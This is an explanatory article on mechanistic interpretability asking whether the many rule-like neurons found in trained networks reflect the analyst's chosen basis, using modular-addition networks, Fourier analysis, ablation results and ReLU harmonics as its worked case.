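# Whether a Neural Network's Many Heuristics Are an Artifact of the Chosen Basis, with Modular Addition as the Test Case

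## What a basis, a heuristic and an algorithm are in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what procedure the network carries out. One of its standard test cases is a small network that learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a prime. Analysts who examine such a network one unit at a time find hundreds of rules, each reacting to an odd-looking set of numbers, but they can also describe the same activity with a one-line formula in sines and cosines. Several groups have concluded that larger networks, including language models doing arithmetic, run on "bags of heuristics", so it matters whether the apparent disorder is in the network or comes from the way analysts describe it.

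### The task and the measurements

Modular addition takes two numbers a and b between 0 and p−1 and returns (a+b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a+b by p. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses the prime p = 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, with 0 following 112.

The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the number's position and 0 everywhere else. The vectors for 5 and 6 are as far apart as those for 5 and 90, so the network has to learn any arithmetic relation between the numbers, including their order, during training.

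A simple network for the task, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, has one hidden layer of neurons. Neuron m holds one weight θₘ[a] for every possible input number. Given a and b, it adds θₘ[a] and θₘ[b] and applies ReLU, the function max(0, x), which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A second set of weights, ξₘ[c], fixes how much the neuron's output adds to the score of each candidate answer c:

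logit(c) = Σₘ ξₘ[c] · max(0, θₘ[a] + θₘ[b])

These scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials to get a probability, so the answer with the largest logit has the highest probability.

Grokking is a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples perfectly. In their main experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of all pairs, and the jump came after around 10,000 passes through the data.

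Three measurements recur in this literature. An ablation removes part of the network's activity, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the behaviour degrades. Activation patching replaces the activity with activity from another run. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which describes arithmetic in language models as a bag of heuristics, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) stored a model's activity on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =". They then ran the model on "226 – 68 =", overwrote one component's activity with the stored values, and measured how far the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. Variance explained is the share of the variation in a quantity that a simpler formula reproduces, where 0% means no better than a constant and 100% means an exact match.

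A good fit does not show that the network uses the quantity, so researchers usually also run ablations. But an ablation requires first choosing how to divide the computation into parts. Nikankin and colleagues ablated neurons, whereas Nanda and colleagues also ablated frequencies by deleting particular waves from the logits. An ablation can confirm that a part matters without showing whether another division would have given a shorter account.

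### Directions in activation space

In linear algebra, a basis is a set of vectors such that every vector in the space is a unique weighted sum of them. In the debate about heuristics, the word can refer to three choices: which directions to use to describe a layer's activity, which elementary functions to use to describe how a neuron depends on the input, and which kinds of rule to look for.

The activity of a layer with 512 neurons is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The neuron basis has one axis per neuron, and rotating the axes gives the same point different coordinates. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares choosing a basis to a problem in reverse-engineering software, where someone who has only the raw contents of a computer's memory must decide where one variable stops and the next begins.

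In a purely linear network, the choice of basis is arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows that multiplying the hidden activity by any rotation and the next layer's weights by the inverse rotation leaves the output unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a basis non-privileged and gives word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, as an example.

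ReLU removes that freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of (1, −1) on one input and (−1, −3) on another. ReLU gives (1, 0) and (0, 0), so later layers can separate the two inputs. If we rotate the sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, they become (1.41, 0) and (1.41, −2.83), and ReLU turns both into (1.41, 0). No later layer can then separate the two inputs, so the rotation has changed the function.

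Swapping the two neurons does no such damage, because the next layer can swap its weights to match. Multiplying a neuron's sum by 3 is also harmless, because the next layer can divide by 3. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved that, for ReLU, the only invertible linear changes that the next layer's weights can undo are reordering neurons, rescaling them by positive factors, and combinations of the two. They also tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

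The neuron basis is special only because of the activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) substituted activation functions that single out other directions, and the networks' activity clustered around those directions instead. Special status also doesn't guarantee that a single neuron means anything. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking what a neuron represents, and they point to many neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers are still studying how well neurons work as a basis for describing language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to look for better directions.

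### Functions of the input

An analyst who stays in the neuron basis still has to choose how to write each neuron's input weights. With one-hot inputs, these weights are a list of p numbers, one for each value of a, so they define a function on the numbers 0 to p−1. The obvious way to write this function is as a sum of p indicator functions, one for each value of a, each multiplied by the weight for that value.

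The Fourier basis replaces the indicators with waves. For an odd prime p it consists of a constant and, for each whole-number frequency k from 1 to (p−1)/2, the two functions

cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p).

The frequency k is the number of times the wave repeats as a runs from 0 to p−1. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency combine into one shifted cosine, α·cos(2πka/p + φ), where α is the magnitude and φ the phase. Frequencies above (p−1)/2 add nothing new, because on whole numbers the cosine of frequency p−k has the same values as the cosine of frequency k. For p = 113, this leaves one constant and 56 sine-cosine pairs, a total of 113 functions, which is also the number of indicators. Every function on 0 to p−1 is a unique weighted sum of these functions, so rewriting it this way loses no information.

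Switching to the Fourier basis does not always reduce the number of terms. A function that is 1 at a single number and 0 elsewhere takes one term in the indicator basis and all p terms in the Fourier basis. So when a list of weights needs only a few Fourier terms, that reflects a property of the weights and not the choice of basis alone.

The modular-addition result rests mainly on this choice of functions. He et al. leave the neurons unchanged and rewrite each neuron's weights in Fourier terms, finding that they follow a single cosine. Nanda et al. also combine neurons into a few directions, so their analysis depends partly on the choice of directions too. ReLU does make the neuron axes special, but this is not evidence against the Fourier reading of a neuron, which does not rotate those axes.

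The choice of basis can hide a lot. For example, suppose p = 7 and a unit fires when cos(2π·3a/7) is greater than 0.5.

| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a mod 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| cos(2π·3a/7) | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| fires | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The unit fires on 0, 2 and 5. These numbers are not all even or all odd, and no two are consecutive. Sorting the inputs by the second row gives the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, which then wraps around to 0. In this order 2, 0 and 5 are next to each other, and the unit detects closeness to 0.

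McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, call such sets *approximate cosets*. A coset is a set of numbers that share a remainder, such as 0 and 3 among the numbers modulo 6, which both leave remainder 0 on division by 3. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, because only 1 and the modulus itself divide it, but it does have approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers one fixed step apart on the circle. The step is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the frequency. Here it is 5, since 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1 modulo 7. One step back from 0 is 2 and one step forward is 5, which gives {2, 0, 5}.

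With p = 7, a list of the numbers on which a unit fires is as short as the formula. With p = 113 and the same threshold, a unit fires on 37 scattered numbers, while the formula still needs only a frequency, a phase and a threshold. This short description is possible only in a language that includes ReLU as well as cosines. For example, a unit that outputs max(0, cos(2π·3a/7) − 0.5) is a single wave plus a constant before the ReLU, but writing its clipped output as a sum of cosines takes a constant and all three available frequencies.

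### The vocabulary of rules

An analyst who labels neurons with rules makes a third choice, often without calling it a basis. Nikankin and colleagues used plots of neuron activity to define a set of types, such as neurons that respond when the operand or the result falls in a certain range, and then used a program to match neurons to these types. A neuron matched a type if the overlap between the prompts that activated it and the prompts the rule predicts exceeded 0.6. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated more of the work for a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They fitted decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the activity of its neurons.

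Both methods can only return rules that their vocabulary can express. If the vocabulary contains only ranges and parities, they describe the unit in the table as three unrelated exceptions. If it also contains the phrase "3a mod 7 is within one step of 0", they describe the unit with one rule. The network, its neurons and their activity are the same in both cases. Widening the vocabulary has a drawback, because with enough phrases, almost any neuron will match one of them.

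### Heuristics, ensembles and compact algorithms

A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favours some answers, without settling the answer alone. A heuristic ensemble, or bag of heuristics, is a collection of such rules whose contributions add up to give the answer. A compact algorithm is a procedure whose full description is much shorter than a list of the network's separate parts and what each does. Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language, including any dictionary the statement relies on. If the dictionary were not counted, any network could be described in one word by defining that word to mean the entire network.

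The p = 7 unit can be extended to show how these definitions interact. Suppose a layer already has the sum s = (a+b) mod 7 and only needs to output it. For each frequency k = 1, 2, 3 and each centre c = 0 to 6, the layer has a unit that fires when cos(2πk(s−c)/7) exceeds 0.5. Each unit fires for a set of three values of s, such as {2, 0, 5}, {6, 0, 1} or {3, 0, 4}, and when it fires it adds one vote for each number in that set. For any s, nine of the 21 units fire, giving the correct answer nine votes and every other number three.

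Each unit votes for three numbers at once, so no single unit can give the answer, and the layer is a heuristic ensemble by the definition above. It is also a compact algorithm, because the second sentence of its construction generates all 21 rules. Both labels can also apply to a trained network. For example, He and colleagues describe their neurons as biased voters in a majority vote and then give a closed formula for the result.

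Researchers disagree about what separates a bag of heuristics from an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the two and conclude that the language models they studied use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on work from summer 2024, draws a similar contrast between many independent rules and "a crisp algorithm with a short description length", although it concedes that a succinct algorithm might exist alongside the rules. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" more broadly, for a template that leaves the low-level details open, just as breadth-first search is the same algorithm whichever data structure stores its queue.

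Part of the disagreement comes from parallel computation. A digital circuit that adds all the columns of two numbers at once consists of many small logical checks. None of them resembles adding by hand, yet a short recipe generates the circuit for any number of digits. A network with a fixed number of layers is under similar pressure to compute many things in parallel, so either hypothesis predicts something like a large set of local rules. An analyst who looks hard enough will also find such rules, because any function on a finite set of inputs can be broken into simple rules if their number is unlimited. Calling a network a bag of heuristics is therefore testable only if it includes the claim that no short recipe generates the rules, and an analyst who has tried only one vocabulary for describing the network has weak grounds for that claim.

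## One trained network described twice, by neurons and by frequencies

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models. It reads three tokens, "a b =", and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. An embedding turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then bring information about a and b to the equals sign, each weighting the two differently, and 512 ReLU neurons process the mixture. A final set of weights converts the neurons' outputs into 113 logits. After grokking, the network was almost always right on pairs outside its training data.

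The network also has a path that bypasses the neurons, but deleting it did not change accuracy. The logits are therefore close to a weighted sum of the 512 activations, and explaining how the network adds requires explaining what those activations are.

### The network as a list of rules

An analyst who works one neuron at a time can run the network on every input pair and record each neuron's activations in a 113-by-113 table. This produces 512 tables of 12,769 entries each, or about 6.5 million numbers. Nanda and colleagues plotted five of these tables as heatmaps, and *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, a personal essay about networks trained on the same kind of task, shows a heatmap for every hidden neuron. The patterns in such plots repeat along both axes. Nanda and colleagues did not write a rule for each neuron, so the rules below are a reconstruction of what such an analyst might write,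 using idealised neurons.

Suppose one neuron comes within 2% of its maximum whenever a and b are both in the set {0, 8, 35, 43, 70, 78, 105}, and its output weights are largest for the same seven numbers as answers. An analyst can describe this as the rule "if a and b are both in the set, favour answers in the set". The rule often helps, since 8 + 35 = 43, and 70 + 78 is 35 modulo 113. But 70 + 105 is 62 modulo 113, which is not in the set, so the neuron gives seven wrong answers a slightly larger boost than the right one.

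Another neuron might respond most strongly to {0, 8, 16, 24, 89, 97, 105}, and a third to the original set with every number shifted up by 5. None of these sets is a range, and each mixes odd and even numbers. A list of 512 such rules would count as a heuristic ensemble.

### The network as a sum of waves

A Fourier transform replaces a neuron's 12,769 activations with the same number of coefficients, one for each combination of a wave in a and a wave in b. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), which applies the transform to a modular-addition transformer, points out that most of these coefficients tend to be negligible.

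Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network runs a procedure they call Fourier multiplication, which starts in the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are noticeably present there, and the later layers use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these frequencies k, the embedding of a number a contains cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), the coordinates of a point on a circle. At frequency 14, the number 60 is 49/113 of the way round the circle and 70 is 76/113 of the way round. The two turns add up to one full circle plus 12/113, which is the same position as 17, the correct answer.

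The network has only the coordinates of the two points, so it needs the angle-addition identities to add the turns. With w short for 2πk/113, they are:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The right-hand sides of the identities contain products, and weighted sums alone cannot multiply one input by another. Attention heads can do this because each head multiplies the information it carries by a weight that depends on a and b. In this network, each head's weighting follows a single frequency. Two heads also carry information mainly at the frequency of their weighting, which produces the kind of product the identities need. The other two have nearly opposite weightings that cancel, so they mostly amplify the embedding. The ReLU neurons perform the remaining multiplication.

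A third identity scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as output weights. The logit adds up the five frequencies, each with its own strength αₖ:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but a single cosine barely separates that answer from some wrong ones. For 60 + 70, where the right answer is 17, the cosine of frequency 14 gives the wrong answer 25 a score of 0.998, because 25 is 8 away from 17 and 14 × 8 is one short of 113. The cosine of frequency 35 gives 25 a score of −0.990. If all five cosines had equal strength, 17 would score 5, 25 would score about 1.4, and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

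The odd-looking sets in the rule list come from the same waves. The set {0, 8, 35, 43, 70, 78, 105} contains the seven numbers closest to 0 on the circle of frequency 42, where neighbours differ by 35. The set containing 16 and 24 is the equivalent for frequency 14, where neighbours differ by 8, and shifting a set by 5 changes the phase. A single formula, max(0, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)), describes how all three neurons respond to their inputs.

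### Fits and ablations

Several measurements support the claim that the real network works this way. The map from neurons to logits has 113 × 512 weights, so the logits could depend on 113 independent combinations of neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that ten combinations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce the map with a residual under 0.55% of the map's size. The map therefore has a rank of approximately 10, and the logits depend on the 512 neurons almost entirely through ten weighted sums.

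If the network uses the identities, each of these sums should vary with a and b as cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). These functions explain 93% to 98% of their variance. For frequency 14, the cosine sum was 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb), with coefficients of nearly equal size and opposite sign, as the identity requires. This is stronger evidence than the low rank, because a map of rank 10 could also have read combinations with unequal coefficients.

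The five-cosine formula, with only five fitted strengths, explains 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million logits for all pairs and all candidate answers. However, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to artificial logits built from a rival algorithm, known as Pizza, and it still explained 81%. A good fit therefore shows that the logits have Fourier structure, but not how the network computes them.

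Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's table of activations with a polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the polynomial as having nine terms: a constant, the sine and cosine for a, the sine and cosine for b, and the four products of an a term and a b term. In 433 of the 512 neurons, one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

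The researchers then changed the network to match the Fourier account and measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
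| Delete all logit components outside the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The polynomials raise the loss by 3%, and deleting the other logit components lowers it by 70%. Both changes are tiny in absolute terms because the loss is already so close to zero that accuracy can barely change. The last row is much more informative, since removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than guessing even though 502 of the 512 dimensions of neuron activity remain.

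The 70% drop also shows that the formula is not an exact copy of the network. The formula describes the part of the network that gets the answers right and leaves out the deleted components, which training also produced, though they were slightly harmful.

Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found that networks that process their inputs in sequence also rely on a few frequencies, but can lose one without much damage. Their performance collapses only as more are deleted.

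The broad result holds for other transformers of the same design. Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points, and each learned its own set of three or four key frequencies. Deleting a network's key frequencies made it perform worse than chance in every case, while deleting all the other frequencies improved its performance.

### What happens to the neurons

Nanda and colleagues described the computation as split up by frequency and "mostly aligned with the neuron basis". This is a narrower claim than saying that neurons are the wrong basis and that the mess disappears once the analyst rotates the activity into the Fourier basis. The transform leaves neuron 0 as the same neuron and describes its activity with a wave instead of a table.

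The output weights divide by frequency in the same way. The researchers sorted the 433 neurons by their best-fitting frequency, which put 44 of them in the group for frequency 14. The output weights of those 44 neurons contain almost nothing except a sine and a cosine of frequency 14. Each of the ten directions therefore draws mainly on one group of neurons. An analyst who started with the neurons and knew which functions to try could have found the groups without rotating the basis.

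The single-cosine neurons that He and colleagues found in a network without attention fit this reading. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that grok with networks that learn the task steadily and found neurons in both that respond mainly to one frequency, so the pattern does not depend on a long delay before generalisation.

The Fourier description is shorter for the logits than for the neurons. Describing the logits takes five frequencies and five strengths. Describing the 433 neurons individually takes a frequency and nine coefficients for each, or almost 3,900 coefficients, though these replace 5.5 million activations. Neurons with the same frequency differ mainly in phase and strength, and why each frequency needs so many neurons is a separate question. If each neuron counts as a rule, the Fourier description keeps all 433 rules and adds the template they share.

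### The neurons that missed the mark

The remaining 79 neurons, about 15% of the layer, fell short of the 85% threshold. Simple clipping by ReLU doesn't explain such low scores on its own. It adds faster waves that the nine terms lack, but by direct calculation a neuron that outputs exactly max(0, cos(wa) + cos(wb)) would still score about 96%. Neurons that fire on only a few inputs would score lower. So would a neuron that stays positive on every input, because ReLU then passes its weighted sum through unchanged, and that sum can contain several frequencies.

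The replacement test left these 79 neurons unchanged, so the rise of only 3% in the loss is evidence about the other 433. The ablations of whole directions cover the entire layer, and they show that the network doesn't need what the 79 neurons contribute outside the ten directions. The neurons may still add something useful inside those directions. Calling the network fully reverse-engineered is therefore fair for its outputs but somewhat overstates what is known about its individual neurons.

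A polynomial fitted to a neuron's activation shows how the activation depends on a and b, but not how attention and ReLU produce it. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a reader's notes on the paper, makes this complaint. The reader could not find the code behind the plot of neuron fits and doubted that the paper explains in detail how the neurons combine a and b. Later researchers have disagreed about this step, and McCracken and colleagues argue that one abstract algorithm underlies the competing accounts.

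### A case where ordinary waves fail

Nguyen's *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) provides evidence that Fourier analysis does not find waves in every network trained on modular arithmetic. He trained the same architecture with the same settings on multiplication modulo 113 and counted the neurons that concentrate more than 85% of their variation at one frequency, as Nanda and colleagues had for addition. With the ordinary Fourier basis, none of the 512 neurons met this threshold.

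Earlier studies had found the same disorder and concluded that multiplication requires all frequencies. Nguyen instead relabelled each input with its discrete logarithm before taking the transform. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, and their product leaves remainder 17, which is 3⁵ modulo 113. When the waves were functions of the exponent instead of the number itself, 496 of the 512 neurons passed the test, and the embedding had only four key frequencies.

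The ordinary Fourier basis can fail badly, so its success on addition is a real finding about those weights. But an analyst who tried only that basis on the multiplication network would have reported hundreds of complicated neurons, and the complication would have come from the labels. Nguyen's evidence consists of fits, without ablations like those in the table, and he saw the mechanism in about 80% of random starting points. He also knew from the algebra of multiplication which relabelling to try.

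### Separating the memorised part from the waves

Before it generalises, the addition network has already memorised its training pairs. Accuracy cannot show how much of its success on those pairs comes from memory and how much from the waves. Nanda and colleagues expected a memorised solution to be spread thinly over all frequencies, so that deleting a few would hardly affect it, while the same deletion would cripple the Fourier algorithm. They turned this into two measures:

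- *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the key-frequency waves in a+b. It shows how well the Fourier part performs alone.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after deleting the key frequencies. It shows how well the network can manage those pairs without the Fourier part.

In the first 1,400 passes through the data, excluded loss fell along with training loss while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was fitting its training pairs without the waves. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss were almost flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network had started to rely on the waves even for pairs it had memorised. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality*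 describes the memorised part as noise that had drowned out the general algorithm until then.

So for thousands of passes, the same 512 neurons contained both a compact algorithm and memorised answers, and the network still failed on new pairs. The question of whether it ran an algorithm or a lookup table at that point has no single answer. The measures require hindsight, since the researchers took the key frequencies from the finished network. They also tried a version without hindsight, which computes excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value, and the curves looked broadly similar.

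The training method affects how well the Fourier description works. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. With 20% of neurons off at a time, these networks reached about 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, but they used eight or nine key frequencies and their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis. The cosine formula explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in their logits. The researchers suspected that training had been too short and that dropout forces networks to keep redundant parts.

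None of the networks grokked when trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many individual weights to exactly zero. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the Fourier algorithm needs computation spread across many neurons, and that a penalty favouring sparsity in the neuron basis works against sparsity in the Fourier basis.

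## Why each frequency needs many neurons

The Fourier description specifies what each neuron computes, but it still leaves many neurons for each frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 44 neurons share frequency 14 and differ mainly in phase. A frequency needs only a cosine and a sine of w(a+b), so the use of more than two neurons needs explaining. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons that share a frequency combine. Earlier researchers had described what enters the neuron layer and what leaves it, but had checked the step in between only by running the network on every input.

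Yip and colleagues used a simpler transformer, with attention fixed to give a and b equal weight. Attention then cannot multiply anything, so the ReLU neurons have to combine the two numbers on their own. Their main network has 512 neurons and adds modulo 59. It learned four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22) and answers every pair correctly.

### From a sum of waves to an integral

Take a neuron with frequency k and phase φ, and again write w for 2πk/p. Before ReLU, its input is a sum of two waves, which a standard identity turns into a product:

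cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = 2 · cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) depends only on the difference between the numbers and is the same for every neuron of that frequency. The other factor contains the sum a+b, but at half the required angle, so the network has to double it.

ReLU and the output weights do this together. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the size of the common factor can move outside as |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. If the factor is negative, the effect is the same as shifting φ by half a turn, which makes no difference once the sum covers all phases. In the trained network, a neuron's output weight for answer c follows cos(wc+2φ), with twice the input phase. Its contribution to the logit of c is therefore proportional to

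|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ)

If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases covering the whole circle, adding up their contributions would mean integrating over φ. Leaving out the common factor, Yip and colleagues showed that

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The phase has disappeared, and what remains is the wave that peaks at the right answer. A real layer has finitely many neurons, so each one acts like a rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve.

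The identity holds because clipping a cosine creates faster waves, called harmonics:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2)cos θ + (2/3π)cos 2θ − (2/15π)cos 4θ + (2/35π)cos 6θ − …

Here θ is w(a+b)/2 + φ, so the cos 2θ term equals cos(w(a+b) + 2φ). As φ makes one full turn, this term goes through two cycles, and so does the output weight cos(wc+2φ). The product of two cosines averages to zero over the turn unless they go through the same number of cycles. Only the cos 2θ term therefore contributes to the integral, which equals (2/3π) · π · cos(w(a+b) − wc), matching the identity.

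### Five neurons are enough and three are not

The same reasoning applies to N evenly spaced phases. Multiplying harmonic n by the output weight gives two waves, one with n−2 cycles per turn of φ and one with n+2. A wave averages to zero over N evenly spaced phases unless N divides its number of cycles, so harmonic n affects the result only if N divides n−2 or n+2.

| Harmonic of ReLU(cos θ) | Coefficient | Size relative to harmonic 2 | With 3 phases | With 5 phases |
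|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 | 1.5 | cancels | cancels |
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.36 | remains | cancels |
| 2 | 0.212 | 1 | remains (wanted) | remains (wanted) |
| 4 | −0.042 | 1/5 | remains | cancels |
| 6 | 0.018 | 3/35 | cancels | cancels |
| 8 | −0.010 | 1/21 | remains | remains |
| 10 | 0.006 | 1/33 | remains | cancels |
| 12 | −0.004 | 3/143 | cancels | remains |

With three phases, harmonic 1 remains and is more than twice as large as the wanted term. With five, the largest error comes from harmonic 8 and is 1/21 as large as the wanted term. Adding a neuron doesn't always help, because with six evenly spaced phases harmonic 4 returns and is a fifth as large as the wanted term.

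For example, five neurons of frequency 1 can compute 1 + 2 modulo 59. The table gives each neuron's activity, without the common factor, and the answer for which its output weight is largest.

| Phase | Activity on 1 + 2 | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.15 | 35 |
| 144° | 0 | 12 |
| 216° | 0 | 47 |
| 288° | 0.46 | 24 |

A neuron's output weights are fixed, so it promotes the same answers whatever the input, and only the strength changes. No neuron favours 3, but the weighted sum of the five output waves peaks at 3.25, which rounds to 3. With three neurons at phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, only the first would be active, and the answer would be 0.

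Direct calculation shows that these five neurons rank the right answer first for all 3,481 pairs. The peak is never off by more than about 1.6 degrees, while half the gap between neighbouring answers is just over 3 degrees. Accuracy alone therefore does not require dozens of neurons per frequency. But the margins are tiny, so giving the right answer a high probability requires very large weights or more frequencies.

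The number of neurons needed also depends on the activation function. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two neurons are enough for exact modular addition if they output the sine of their input. One neuron can then compute sin(w(a+b)) and the other cos(w(a+b)), with no unwanted harmonics to cancel. The paper also proves a minimum width for ReLU networks, but that minimum is zero or less when only two numbers are added, so it doesn't rule out any width for this task.

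He et al. ran a good test of the role of harmonic 2. They trained a ReLU network to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² and x⁴, which all produce harmonic 2 from a cosine. With x and x³, which produce only odd harmonics, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing.

### How closely trained networks follow the integral

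A trained network can have the right frequencies but not the phases the integral requires, so Yip and colleagues examined the weights on both sides of the ReLU. For most neurons in their main network, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the input to the ReLU and over 98% in the output weights. Among the neurons of frequency 12, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, with over 99% of the variance explained.

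They then treated each neuron's strength as the width of a rectangle and compared the rectangles' total area with the exact integral. The relative error was between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency. Five perfectly spaced neurons would achieve about the same error, although frequency 12 alone has about 116 neurons, judging by the gaps between phases.

The spacing explains why such a large group isn't more accurate. The gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Yip and colleagues call this roughly uniform, but independent random phases would produce gaps that vary about as much. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. However, the convergence is slow. By direct calculation, 116 random phases with equal strengths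 would typically miss the integral by about a quarter of its size. The trained network does about five times better, so its strengths or its phases must partly compensate for the uneven gaps.

Yip and colleagues also bounded the network's error without running it on every input. The curve being integrated is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle's width and position limit how far its area can be from the area under the curve. Adding these limits over all neurons, with an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double, gives a single error bound that holds for every a, b and c. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons and possible answers, which is less than the number of parameters.

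| Frequency | Actual relative error | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound below 1 shows that the weights carry out at least a rough version of the integral. But these bounds are 11 to 16 times larger than the actual errors, because the calculation takes the worst case for every rectangle and does not account for errors that cancel. The bounds also cover only the main part of the computation, and Yip and colleagues list a bound on the complete logits as future work.

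The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different starting points, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. In 78 of those 100, doubling the input phase predicted the output phase well for all key frequencies. Only 54 had phase gaps whose mean exceeded their standard deviation, which is weak evidence of even spacing because random phases often pass that test too. The accuracy of the integral is more convincing, with errors below 10% in 82% of the frequency groups across the 100 networks.

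He and colleagues found a similar arrangement in their network without attention. Its 512 neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies, with about 47 neurons per frequency. Output phases are double the input phases, the phases are spread nearly uniformly around the circle, and all neurons have similar strengths. They also built 128-neuron networks by hand and varied how much of the circle the phases covered. The loss was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the phases covered the full circle and 4.82 when they covered only a fifth of it, which is worse than the 3.14 from guessing.

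### Pairs that one frequency handles badly

The integral removes the phases but not the common factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which weakens a frequency's contribution for some pairs. In the network that adds modulo 59, when the two inputs are 27 apart, frequency 12 has only 3% of its full strength, while frequency 18 has 73%, frequency 21 has 34% and frequency 22 has 98%. Having several frequencies therefore helps the network handle pairs for which one of them contributes almost nothing.

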